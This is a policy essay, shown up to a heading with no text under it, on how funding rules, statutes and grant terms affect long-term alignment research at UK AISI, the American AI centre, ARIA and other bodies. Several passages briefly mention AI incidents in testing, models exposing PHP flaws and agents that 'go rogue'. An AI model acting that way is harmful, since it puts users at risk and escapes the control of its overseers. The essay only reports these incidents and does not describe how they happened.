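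Parliament also votes on spending every year, through documents called estimates. For each department, MPs approve limits on day-to-day spending and investment, and the cash to pay for them. They almost never reject an estimate, and because they approve part of the next year's money in advance, Britain doesn't have American-style shutdowns. But MPs vote on each department's totals, not on UK AISI's budget, so ministers can shrink the institute without MPs' approval. According to figures in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (Horton, 2026), DSIT's budget for 2026/27 was almost £1 billion higher than its final budget for the year before. UK AISI's planned funding fell by £6 million.

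Ministers can also move money during the year. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide, and that it would "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". An alignment programme in its second year, with no useful results yet, could easily fit that description. In March 2021 the British research funder UKRI learned that its overseas aid money for the coming year would be about £120 million less than it had already committed, and it had to cut projects that were under way.

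Another weakness of the DSIT plan is that the department no longer exists. The Cabinet Office should inherit UK AISI's budget, and the revised estimates, normally published in February, should show how much money moved.

Finally, the chancellor can announce extra money in the yearly Budget, though such announcements are not always secure. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects announced under Sunak, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had set no money aside for them. It revived the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2025.

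In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money, although it gives one ("over the next three years") for £23 million going to another body, the AI Economics Institute. If UK AISI receives the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will be £100 million a year until March 2030. If it all comes in 2027/28, the budget will rise to £180 million that year and then return to £60 million. A one-year increase could pay for computing, but it would be a poor basis for hiring people for a four-year programme.

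### Six times or eight times?

Press reports disagree about how much more funding UK AISI has than the American centre. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that it had almost six times as much, while the Associated Press put the American allocation at around an eighth of the British budget in November. These estimates can both be right, because Transformer's figure of about $15 million for the American centre includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The British figure also depends on the year.

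The table shows the four possible ratios at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million.

| UK AISI's budget | Against $10 million (appropriation only) | Against $15 million (with half the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

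Transformer's ratio matches the top right figure, and the Associated Press's ratio matches the bottom left, although neither published its calculation. The ratio of eight is more informative for a long programme because the loan will run out. None of these ratios includes the extra £120 million.

### What a director can promise

Suppose, using invented figures, that the American centre can spend $2 million a year on outside alignment research, and that a university group costs $500,000 a year for four years. Each year, the funding has an 85% chance of being renewed for the next, and once it stops it does not come back.

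The director could start four groups at once, each with guaranteed funding for one year and three more years "subject to the availability of funds", the usual wording in American agreements. Each group would then have a 61% chance (0.85 cubed) of receiving all its money, so on average about 2.5 of the four would finish. A professor would hesitate to take on a doctoral student on those terms.

Alternatively, the director could pay one group for all four years at the start, and add another group each year that the money arrives. On average, 3.2 groups would get money over the four years. This pays for as much research on average as the first method, but never leaves a group without money halfway through. It is slower, because only one group would have finished after four years and the last might finish in the seventh.

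NIST should be able to pay in advance like this because its research money doesn't expire. The protection is incomplete, since the Trump administration terminated many existing research grants in 2025. A British director has less freedom to pay early, because Treasury rules discourage paying before a recipient needs the money and limit how much a department can carry into the next year. But the director could sign a four-year agreement with a break clause and cite the £60 million a year in the government's plan.

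Neither director can pay an employee's salary four years in advance, but either can give the alignment team first claim on whatever money arrives. If the team costs $2 million out of a $10 million budget, the budget could fall by 80% before the team lost any money, though other work would be cut first. The next director could end this arrangement immediately.

### What unstable funding does to research

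There is good evidence that even short funding gaps do lasting damage to scientific careers. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), by Wei Yang Tham and colleagues, examines laboratories with an R01, the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It compares laboratories whose grants were renewed on time with those that waited more than 30 days, using university payroll records, tax data and the 2020 census to follow the people who worked there.

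In laboratories with only one such grant, an interruption raised the chance that a worker was no longer employed in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Workers who remained employed in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues without an interruption. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were among the worst affected.

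The laboratories were not randomly chosen for delay, so problems they already had may explain some of the difference. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing how the two groups changed over time. A government institute also differs from a university laboratory because it can often keep paying its staff from a larger budget. The American centre, with one small allocation, resembles a laboratory with a single grant more than UK AISI does.

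The case for longer funding rests on *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), a study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied mainly on NIH grants. The institute funds a person for five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets about two more years of funding. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project and were less forgiving of failure.

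After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, the study estimated that Howard Hughes support raised the number of papers they published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published about a third more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests that they were taking more risks.

These effects are large, but the length of the funding may not explain all of them. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists more money, prestige and expert feedback, and it chose people it expected to do well. The adjustment accounts only for measured differences. For an alignment team, the most relevant feature may be the two years' notice, because a government could copy it cheaply. A minister could still end the programme, but the researchers would have time to finish experiments and publish what they had.

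### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the United States began to build in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. It needed about a decade of construction before physicists could run their first experiment, and Congress had to renew its funding every year.

Congress funded the collider for several years, but the estimated cost kept rising, and most of the foreign partners expected to share it did not join. In 1992 the House voted to end the project and the Senate saved it. In 1993 the estimate reached about $11 billion, and Congress had many new members who had promised to reduce the deficit. President Clinton supported the collider but proposed building it more slowly, which would have lowered the yearly cost but raised the total. The House voted against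 it again in June, by nearly two to one. The Senate again voted to keep it, but in October the House rejected the compromise between the two chambers and the project ended. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel.

Physicists cannot run experiments on an unfinished accelerator, so almost all of the project's scientific value would have come after completion. This is an extreme case of the problem with late results in the simple model of interruption. Physicists found the Higgs boson, one of the collider's main targets, in Europe in 2012.

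The collider's cancellation was due to its rising cost as well as the yearly votes. The cost had more than doubled, and the votes gave Congress a chance to stop the project, which many scientists in other fields were glad to see. An alignment programme is far cheaper and can publish as it goes. A programme that costs $2 million is unlikely to provoke a debate in the House, so it is more likely to disappear in a reallocation that Congress never votes on than to end the way the collider did.

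### Do incidents raise budgets for long?

Britain's funding increase in October 2026 followed several months of alarming news. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, linked the increase to incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days before the Treasury's announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

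The incidents probably contributed to the increase, but they were not the only cause. The industry body techUK had asked for more UK AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase a "welcome win" for the organisation. Burnham had also taken a personal interest in the institute since July.

The same summer's events had much less effect on funding in the United States. Jay Obernolte told the House hearing in July that the attack on Hugging Face underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported, but the centre was still running on $10 million a year in December. This was partly because the House committee had finished its spending bill in May, two months before the attack, and stopgap bills are designed to keep old budgets in place. A British chancellor can respond to an incident within weeks, while an American agency may have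 to wait for the next yearly bill, when legislators may be worried about something else.

Older cases show that money voted after a shock can last, but doesn't always. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, NIH's spending on biodefence research rose from about $50 million a year to more than $1.5 billion within two years, and it stayed above $1 billion for well over a decade. But federal grants that helped states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in fiscal 2002 to about $675 million in fiscal 2020, the year Covid-19 arrived.

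A large budget increase can also cause problems when it ends. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then held it roughly flat. Universities had meanwhile expanded their laboratories and trained more scientists, who then competed for the same money. The success rate for research grant applications fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 20% in 2006. UK AISI could face a smaller version of this problem if it uses the £120 million to hire more staff and the money runs out in 2028.

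Money granted after an incident also tends to go towards responding to incidents. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security (2026). HM Treasury said that UK AISI's £120 million was for testing, research and technical standards but didn't give a share for each, so all of it could go to testing without breaking any promise.

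The next spending review will be the best test of whether the increase lasts. If the Treasury gives UK AISI well over £60 million a year after the £120 million is spent, it will have accepted a permanently larger institute. A separate allocation for alignment research would be even better evidence, especially if the Treasury kept it after a year without a serious incident.

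## Legal protection and its limits

A spending review can set UK AISI's budget for four years, but no law requires the institute to exist. Rishi Sunak created it by announcement, and a later prime minister could close it the same way. The American centre is similarly exposed because, as FedScoop noted, it "lacks a formal authorization from Congress".

A statute can protect a research body's existence, remit, leadership or funding. If the body's existence is protected, a minister needs the legislature's agreement to close it. A protected remit lists work the body must do. Protected leaders serve fixed terms, and a minister can dismiss them only for stated reasons. Protected funding is a sum the government must pay for several years. Few statutes protect all four, and a long alignment programme can fail if any one is unprotected.

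The table compares the two AI institutes with three older bodies. ARIA is a British funder of high-risk research, the National Science Board oversees a leading American funder of basic research, and the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress until 1995.

| Body | Existence | Remit | Leadership | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No legal protection | No legal protection | No legal protection | A plan to March 2030 that ministers can change |
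| American centre | No legal protection | No legal protection | No legal protection | Up to $10 million, voted yearly |
| American centre under H.R. 9363, a bill before Congress | Five years | A list of duties, mainly testing and security | No fixed term | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress votes it |
| ARIA | Ministers cannot dissolve it before February 2032 | Broad, with no research fields named | Ministers appoint the chair | No guaranteed sum |
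| National Science Board | Only Congress can abolish it | Duties set by law | Six-year terms, with no limit on dismissal | Voted yearly |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Created by a law that is still in force | Duties set by law | Six-year term for the director, under a board from both parties | Voted yearly until 1995 |

### How long government agencies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman traced 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85%, still existed in 1973. He counted an agency as surviving if it had remained a distinct organisation, even if its name, staff and duties had changed. By that rule, the American AI centre has survived all its name changes.

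David Lewis reached a very different result from Kaufman's in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62% of them had ended by 1997. The results differ mainly because Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years, including many emergency bodies from the Depression and the Second World War. The agencies on his 1923 list had also already survived their early years, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation.

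Kaufman's figures imply that about 0.3% of agencies closed each year, which gives an agency roughly a 1% chance of closing during a four-year programme. Lewis's figure implies that nearly 5% closed each year, or roughly a 17% chance over four years, if agencies in his period began at an even rate and always faced the same risk. New institutes resemble Lewis's agencies more than Kaufman's. Both figures understate the danger to research, because a programme can end while its agency carries on.

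Lewis found that agencies were more likely to end after opponents of the people who had created them came to power. In a later study (2004), he found that agencies lasted longer if their designers had insulated them from the president by placing them outside the cabinet departments, putting a board in charge, giving board members fixed terms, or limiting how many members could come from one party. Popularity may explain some of this effect, since legislators are likely to give the strongest protection to agencies that many of them want to keep. Neither UK AISI nor the American centre has any of these protections.

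### ARIA, which ministers cannot close before 2032

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ministers dissolve ARIA, but not until 24 February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and only after consulting ARIA. Britain must hold at least two general elections in ten years, so this protection was designed to outlast a change of government.

The Act also allows ARIA to back research that will probably fail, provided the possible benefits are large enough. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light* (2022), noted that the Act does not specify which research areas ARIA should pursue. A minister therefore cannot object that a project falls outside a legal list of subjects.

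Ministers still have a lot of influence over ARIA. They decide how much money it gets, and the Act sets no minimum. The £800 million planned for ARIA's first four years was a government commitment, not a legal right, so a hostile minister could leave ARIA open with almost nothing to spend. Ministers also appoint the chair and can give ARIA binding directions on national security grounds. That power matters more for AI than for most subjects, because British ministers now describe even loss of control over AI as a security problem.

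ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024 with £59 million, is one of the largest public attempts at long-term alignment research. It aims to get mathematical evidence that an AI system will act safely in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Researchers first build a mathematical model of the grid and define precisely which outcomes count as safe. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the outcomes will be safe, and a much simpler program checks the proof. People need to trust the checker and the model of the grid, but not the AI system that wrote the proof. The model is the weak point, because if it is inaccurate, a plan with a correct proof can still cause a blackout.

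A law that keeps ministers out still leaves the body's own managers free to change course, as ARIA did with this programme. It had planned to spend £18 million on a new organisation for the machine-learning part of the work, but apparently dropped the idea as companies' general-purpose models became better at mathematics. It concentrated more on the mathematical tools instead. There is no sign that a minister asked for this. The decision may well have been right, but a researcher who had hoped to join the new organisation lost the opportunity, as they would have if a minister had cancelled it.

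### The National Science Board, which exists without members

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to set the policies of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints 24 members for six years each. Congress staggered the original terms so that eight ended every second year. A president who took office in January 2025 and kept to this timetable would have filled eight places in 2026 and another eight in 2028, if nobody had left early, so he would not have appointed a majority until his fourth year.

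On 24 April 2026, the Trump administration emailed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Foundation's science advisory board to end their terms immediately. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported that they got no explanation. Barack Obama had appointed one of them, the biologist Roger Beachy, and Trump had reappointed him.

The White House later cited *Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges, whom the Senate does not confirm. Taylor (2026) reported in *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* that the board had known about the ruling and had been careful to present its positions as recommendations. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, objected in NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National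 Science Board as an attack on research* (2026) that if the board's powers were unconstitutional, replacing its members would not fix the problem.

Congress had unintentionally helped create this argument. Board members used to need Senate confirmation, but Congress removed the requirement in 2012 to speed up appointments. It had also never limited the president's power to dismiss them. Under the law, the NSF's director serves for six years "unless sooner removed by the President", and board members serve a term with no rule about removal.

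The board's legal duties had already weakened in practice. One is to approve the NSF's budget, but several members told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the White House budget office had instructed the NSF's leaders not to share spending details with the board. The board's approval means little if officials can withhold those details.

The board still exists in law because only Congress can abolish it, but by late November there was no public sign of new members. The NSF has had no confirmed director since April 2025, and its acting director, Brian Stone, plans to leave at the end of the year, according to *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026). On 18 November a Senate committee declined to vote on Trump's nominee, James O'Neill, because its Republican chairman doubted O'Neill's independence (FedScoop, *Senate panel drops vote on Trump's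 pick to head National Science Foundation*). The Senate can keep out an unsuitable nominee by refusing to confirm them, but doing so can also leave an agency without a leader for longer.

### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could have written stronger protection for the board's members, but the Supreme Court has since made such protection much harder to defend. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot require the president to have a good reason for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported fixed terms at many agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

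On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, upholding its governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI institute founded in 2023 is unlikely to qualify on that basis.

A research centre might still argue that the *Slaughter* ruling does not apply to it. The court's examples of executive power were writing binding rules for private parties, judging cases and suing in federal court, and a centre that only does research does none of these. But the majority also reasoned that all power in the executive branch belongs to the president, and it overruled anything left of *Humphrey's Executor*. A director who relied on a fixed term could not be sure which part of the opinion a later court would follow.

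Legal protection from dismissal is also uncertain for less senior officials. The director of the American centre works under NIST and the commerce secretary, so courts would probably treat the director as an "inferior officer", an official whom a more senior officer supervises. In two older cases, the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress still can.

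The Congressional Research Service listed other ways for Congress to limit a president's control. Congress could require Senate confirmation for more posts, or forbid a board to act unless a certain number of members are present. These measures suit regulators better than research bodies, because a regulator's existing rules stay in place when it cannot act, whereas a research body needs a working board to approve its next experiment.

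Congress could also require notice before a dismissal, but a similar requirement did not protect inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

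### The Office of Technology Assessment, which had a law but no money

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent advice on science and technology. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its director served a six-year term. The office belonged to Congress, so the president had no power over its leaders and the problems of the National Science Board could not arise.

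The office's budget was easier to attack. Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's own spending was an obvious place to start. The office cost about $22 million a year and had about 140 permanent staff. The House voted narrowly to keep a smaller version, but the final spending bill funded only its closure. The office shut on 29 September 1995, less than 11 months after the election.

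Critics had complained that its reports, which often took two years, came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. An alignment programme could easily attract the same complaint. To defend it in a budget debate, supporters need a result that a legislator has already used, which is another reason to publish useful work along the way.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it again, but attempts to do so have failed. The law preserved the office's legal basis, but not its staff or the reports they were working on. Part of the office's function resumed in 2002, seven years after it closed, when the Government Accountability Office began producing technology assessments. The Government Accountability Office expanded this work in 2019.

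### What H.R. 9363 would protect

On 18 June 2026, Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) in the U.S. House of Representatives with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The bill would write the American AI centre into law. It would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, and three months to appoint a director.

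Under the bill, the centre would have mostly familiar duties: making voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating American and foreign systems, and helping NIST's laboratories write standards. It could not regulate companies, and no government body could regulate them using information they gave the centre. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. This would make it easier to compete with AI companies for researchers, though 15 is a small number for a centre that has to test every important new model.

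The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. According to the committee's record, it also made changes that are useful for alignment research. It added research on explainability and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, which could help researchers check whether a model is being honest. The original text had mentioned interpretability only as a subject for standards. The committee also directed the centre to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. If these changes became law, the centre would for the first time have a legal basis for at least part of an alignment programme.

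The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's present allocation. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he did not think anyone could yet know the right figure. Transformer gave another reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on technical experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher sum but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

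Transformer argued that the bill would help insulate the centre from political influence. It would protect the centre's existence, but little else. The bill gives the director no fixed term, so the White House could still have had Collin Burns removed just as quickly. It leaves the publication of model assessments to the director's discretion. This would give the director legal grounds to refuse an official who demanded silence, but few directors would refuse someone who could dismiss them. The bill also does not stop the White House from borrowing the centre's senior staff.

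It would also give the director a right to take part in White House discussions between agencies on AI policy and to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages. Legislators could then learn of a change in priorities from the report rather than from a former official's comments to a journalist.

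The bill would also expire five years after becoming law. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, nine months before the last year of authorised money ran out. A four-year programme would have to begin in the first year to be sure of finishing in time, and the centre would spend part of that year appointing a director and hiring staff. The commerce secretary could keep the centre open after the law lapsed, but it would then have no more legal protection than it has now.

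By the start of December 2026 the bill did not appear to have gone beyond the committee. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Leaders could still attach the text to a larger bill that Congress has to pass, but they had only a few weeks left, and Congress still had spending bills to finish in that time.

After the November elections, Democrats will run the committees that write the next version of the bill, which may help the centre's budget. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop. Democrats could also require the centre to publish, since they have complained about its silence. But a new bill would have to start over, and the president, whose officials ordered that silence, would still have to sign it.

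Obernolte had earlier included the centre in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. That draft would have moved the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing the organisations that audit AI models. It would also have overridden many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed the override, so Obernolte and his Democratic co-author began to pursue parts of the draft separately. The centre's legal protection therefore depends partly on disputes unrelated to its research.

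### The British promise

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour said in the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the planned law would also make UK AISI an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day.

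The government then delayed the law several times. By the start of December 2026, Parliament had passed no law giving the institute a legal basis. The move to the Cabinet Office instead brought the institute closer to the prime minister.

Kyle benefited from the lack of a statute. Three months after he promised one, he changed the institute's name and priorities with a press release. If a statute had listed bias among the institute's subjects, he would have needed Parliament's approval to drop it. Ministers therefore have a practical reason to keep postponing the legislation, whatever they think of the institute.

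British law could protect a director better than American law now can. Parliament has given the head of the National Audit Office, which checks how the government spends money, a single ten-year term that only a vote of both Houses can end early. No British court could strike that down, because Parliament can make any law it likes, but this also means Parliament can undo any protection it has given. In 2011 Parliament passed a law to make early elections difficult, and in October 2019 it set that law aside within three days to hold one. A government with a comfortable majority could easily abolish a statutory AI institute, but it would have to do so in public.

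An arm's-length institute might also lose some of its influence. UK AISI now briefs the prime minister directly, and its access to the intelligence agencies and to unreleased models may depend partly on being inside the government. A law could protect that access, but it could not make a prime minister interested in the advice. The institute's alignment team has less need to be inside the government than its testers do, so there is a case for moving only long-term research into a separate legal body.

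### Should the law protect a research programme?

Some people think governments should keep direct control of the research they pay for. Gennady Samorodnitsky, a Cornell professor who has received NSF grants, told NPR that deciding what is best for society is the government's task, and that it makes the decisions because "the money comes from the government". Babin defended the dismissal of the National Science Board in similar terms, saying that every president expects advisers to follow executive and legislative priorities.

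This is a good argument for letting elected governments decide how much alignment research to fund, but a weaker one for letting them choose which proof a mathematician should attempt or which results the public may see. British research funding has long relied on a convention that separates these choices from decisions about the overall budget. Legislators are also elected, so a statute can express democratic priorities just as a minister's instruction can. The objection is strongest when one government uses a law to constrain the next. A ten-year ban on closing a body lasts longer than any British parliament, and a new government could fairly ask why its predecessor should control its spending for so long.

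Keivan Stassun, an astronomer whom Trump dismissed from the board, told NPR that it existed to protect investments that "may not pay off for a generation". Ministers who expect to leave within a year or two have little reason to make such investments, even when their voters would want them. A legislature can correct for this by making the choice in advance. This justifies legal protection only if somebody has good grounds to expect a later benefit, and such grounds are harder to establish for alignment research than for a telescope.

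Protected bodies can also stagnate, because a team with a secure budget may keep working on an idea long after the evidence suggests it won't work. For example, if the problem of obfuscated arguments turned out to have no practical solution, UK AISI's alignment team would have to give up much of its work on debate, and researchers who had spent years on it might be slow to agree. How common this is can't be determined from the studies of agency survival, because Kaufman and Lewis counted how long agencies lasted and did not judge the quality of their work.

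A minister is badly placed to notice that a line of mathematical research has failed. Outside scientists could do this better if the law required them to review the programme every few years and publish their findings. ARIA's change to Safeguarded AI is some evidence that a protected body can correct itself, although nobody outside the agency can yet tell whether the new plan is better.

The effect of a review date depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under H.R. 9363, the centre's legal protection would end automatically, so its opponents would only have to block a new law, which is easy in a divided Congress. A law could instead require a review after five years but let the programme continue unless legislators voted to end it. This would make it harder to close a programme for purely political reasons, but also harder to close a bad one.

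A more practical objection is that AI changes faster than the law. The 16 June draft of H.R. 9363, for example, listed threats such as tampering with a model or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. Nine days later the committee added standards for AI agents and the study of automated AI research. If the bill had passed without these additions, the centre's legal duties would have left out two of the most important developments of 2026, and Congress might have taken years to amend those duties.

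To try to reduce this problem, the bill lets NIST define which advanced systems it covers and update that definition, and it allows the director to do anything else necessary for the centre's main activities. ARIA's law goes further and names no research fields. Such broad wording is slow to become outdated, but it does not protect any particular subject. ARIA's managers could lawfully stop all their alignment research at any time, and a director of the American centre could use the same flexibility to avoid starting any.

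A law could avoid both problems by naming the question and leaving the method open. It could require an institute to study whether advanced AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to publish its findings unless publication would be dangerous. That wording would have covered the debate proposal in 2018 and would cover the monitoring of AI agents in 2026. It would be difficult to enforce, because a director who disliked the subject could meet the duty with one small project and a short annual report. Legislators could guard against this by reserving a share of the budget for the work, but they would then have to defend that share in every budget vote.

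## Grants, partners and treaties that put research at a distance

A government can also pay people outside its own institute to do alignment research. A university group with a grant keeps its staff, computers and results when a minister renames an institute or closes a department. How much protection this gives depends on who chooses the projects and how easily the government can stop paying.

### The Haldane principle

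Under the Haldane principle, a long-standing British convention, ministers decide how much public money goes to research, and researchers decide which projects deserve it. The principle is named after Richard Haldane, who led a review of government organisation in 1918. His report said that departments should control the research they need for their own work, but that research of general use should be further from ministers.

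The Haldane principle had no legal force for most of its history, and governments sometimes bent it. In the early 1970s, for example, they moved part of the research councils' money to departments, which commissioned research as customers. The principle entered British law through the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which created the research funder UKRI. While the Act was still a bill, the Soft Machines blog post *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* pointed out that the text gave ministers the power to direct UKRI and did not mention Haldane. Parliament later added a definition, as Naomi Weir of the Campaign for Science and Engineering described. Under the principle, funders should decide on each proposal only after its quality and likely impact have been assessed, for example through peer review.

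The legal protection is modest. A minister must "have regard to" the principle when giving UKRI money, setting conditions or issuing directions, so the minister must consider it but need not follow it. The minister still sets the amounts, and UKRI must obey directions about how to allocate them. A minister could therefore tell UKRI to spend £50 million on alignment, or far less, and the principle would mainly affect who picks the projects.

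The duty also applies only to the money that ministers give to UKRI. UK AISI's grants are made under the Science and Technology Act 1965, which does not mention the principle. Ministers can leave the choice of alignment projects to experts, but the law does not require them to.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 as a £15 million fund for researchers anywhere in the world. The grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project, with larger sums possible. It listed two research questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

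The founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined in February 2026, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, would administer OpenAI's money and that OpenAI would have no influence over which projects received it.

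More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and gave each applicant an adviser from its own staff. A separate panel then assessed the final proposals, so the selection followed the Haldane principle in practice. The 60 winners work in fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Some examples are:

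- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues study the incentives and rules around AI systems, including whether designing a system to forget some information could make its behaviour easier to shape.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, because it follows a known probability distribution.
- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

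These questions could occupy a group for many years, but the grants are short. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general, though these limits were not strict. UK AISI also said it would pay doctoral students for their work on a project but did not intend to fund a full four-year doctorate.

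It is unclear what will follow these grants. When the government announced the awards in DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it said a second round would open that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" in *The Alignment Project*, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

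UK AISI gave no reason on that page. Since February, the government had abolished the department whose website handled the applications. Some of UK AISI's alignment researchers had also left to found a non-profit called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in June in *Import AI 461*. Either change could have delayed a second round, as could a lack of money. Sequent has since become Resolution and received a large private grant. It plans to spend a small part of that grant on other people's alignment research, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, so some groups may get their next grant from Resolution.

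### What the British government has promised

DSIT's published standard agreement for Alignment Project grants commits the government to very little. The table shows the terms that matter most for a long project.

| Term | Effect on a long project |
|---|---|
| Either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice, without giving a reason | The group has about six weeks to find other money |
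| The department can change the amount or the scope with reasonable written notice | A new minister could redirect a project without ending it |
| The department pays in arrears, normally every month | The university has to cover the costs first |
| The department can reclaim unspent money at the end of the financial year | The group can't build up a reserve |
| The university needs the department's consent to accept matching money | The department can block a second funder |
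| The university owns the results | The researchers can continue the work elsewhere |

Suppose UK AISI gives a group £300,000 for six months and the group spends it evenly. If a minister ends the grant soon after it starts, the notice period covers only about £70,000 of further work. The department would not pay for dismissing staff, so a careful university might avoid relying on the grant to hire anyone.

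The agreement's general terms allow three months' notice, but the covering letter shortens this to 30 working days. Applicants cannot ask for the longer period, because the terms are "not subject to negotiation", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The department can also stop paying and demand its money back if it thinks a project has not made satisfactory progress. UK AISI told applicants it would consider valid reasons for an unfinished project, but the condition is still awkward for a mathematician whose proof may turn out to be impossible.

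Officials have ordinary reasons for such terms. They have to account for public money, and a short grant lets them try out a researcher who has never worked on alignment. Owning the results is also valuable to grantees, and a better arrangement than an employee of the institute would have.

The university's contract is with the department, not UK AISI, so closing the institute would not by itself end a grant. But a government that wanted to stop the research could do so by giving six weeks' written notice.

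Other funders can set their own terms, and the projects they support could continue if Britain withdrew. Having several funders protects the field of alignment research better than it protects any particular group, because a group with one funder can still lose all its funding. It is unclear how many of the 60 projects have more than one funder.

### The Canadian arrangement

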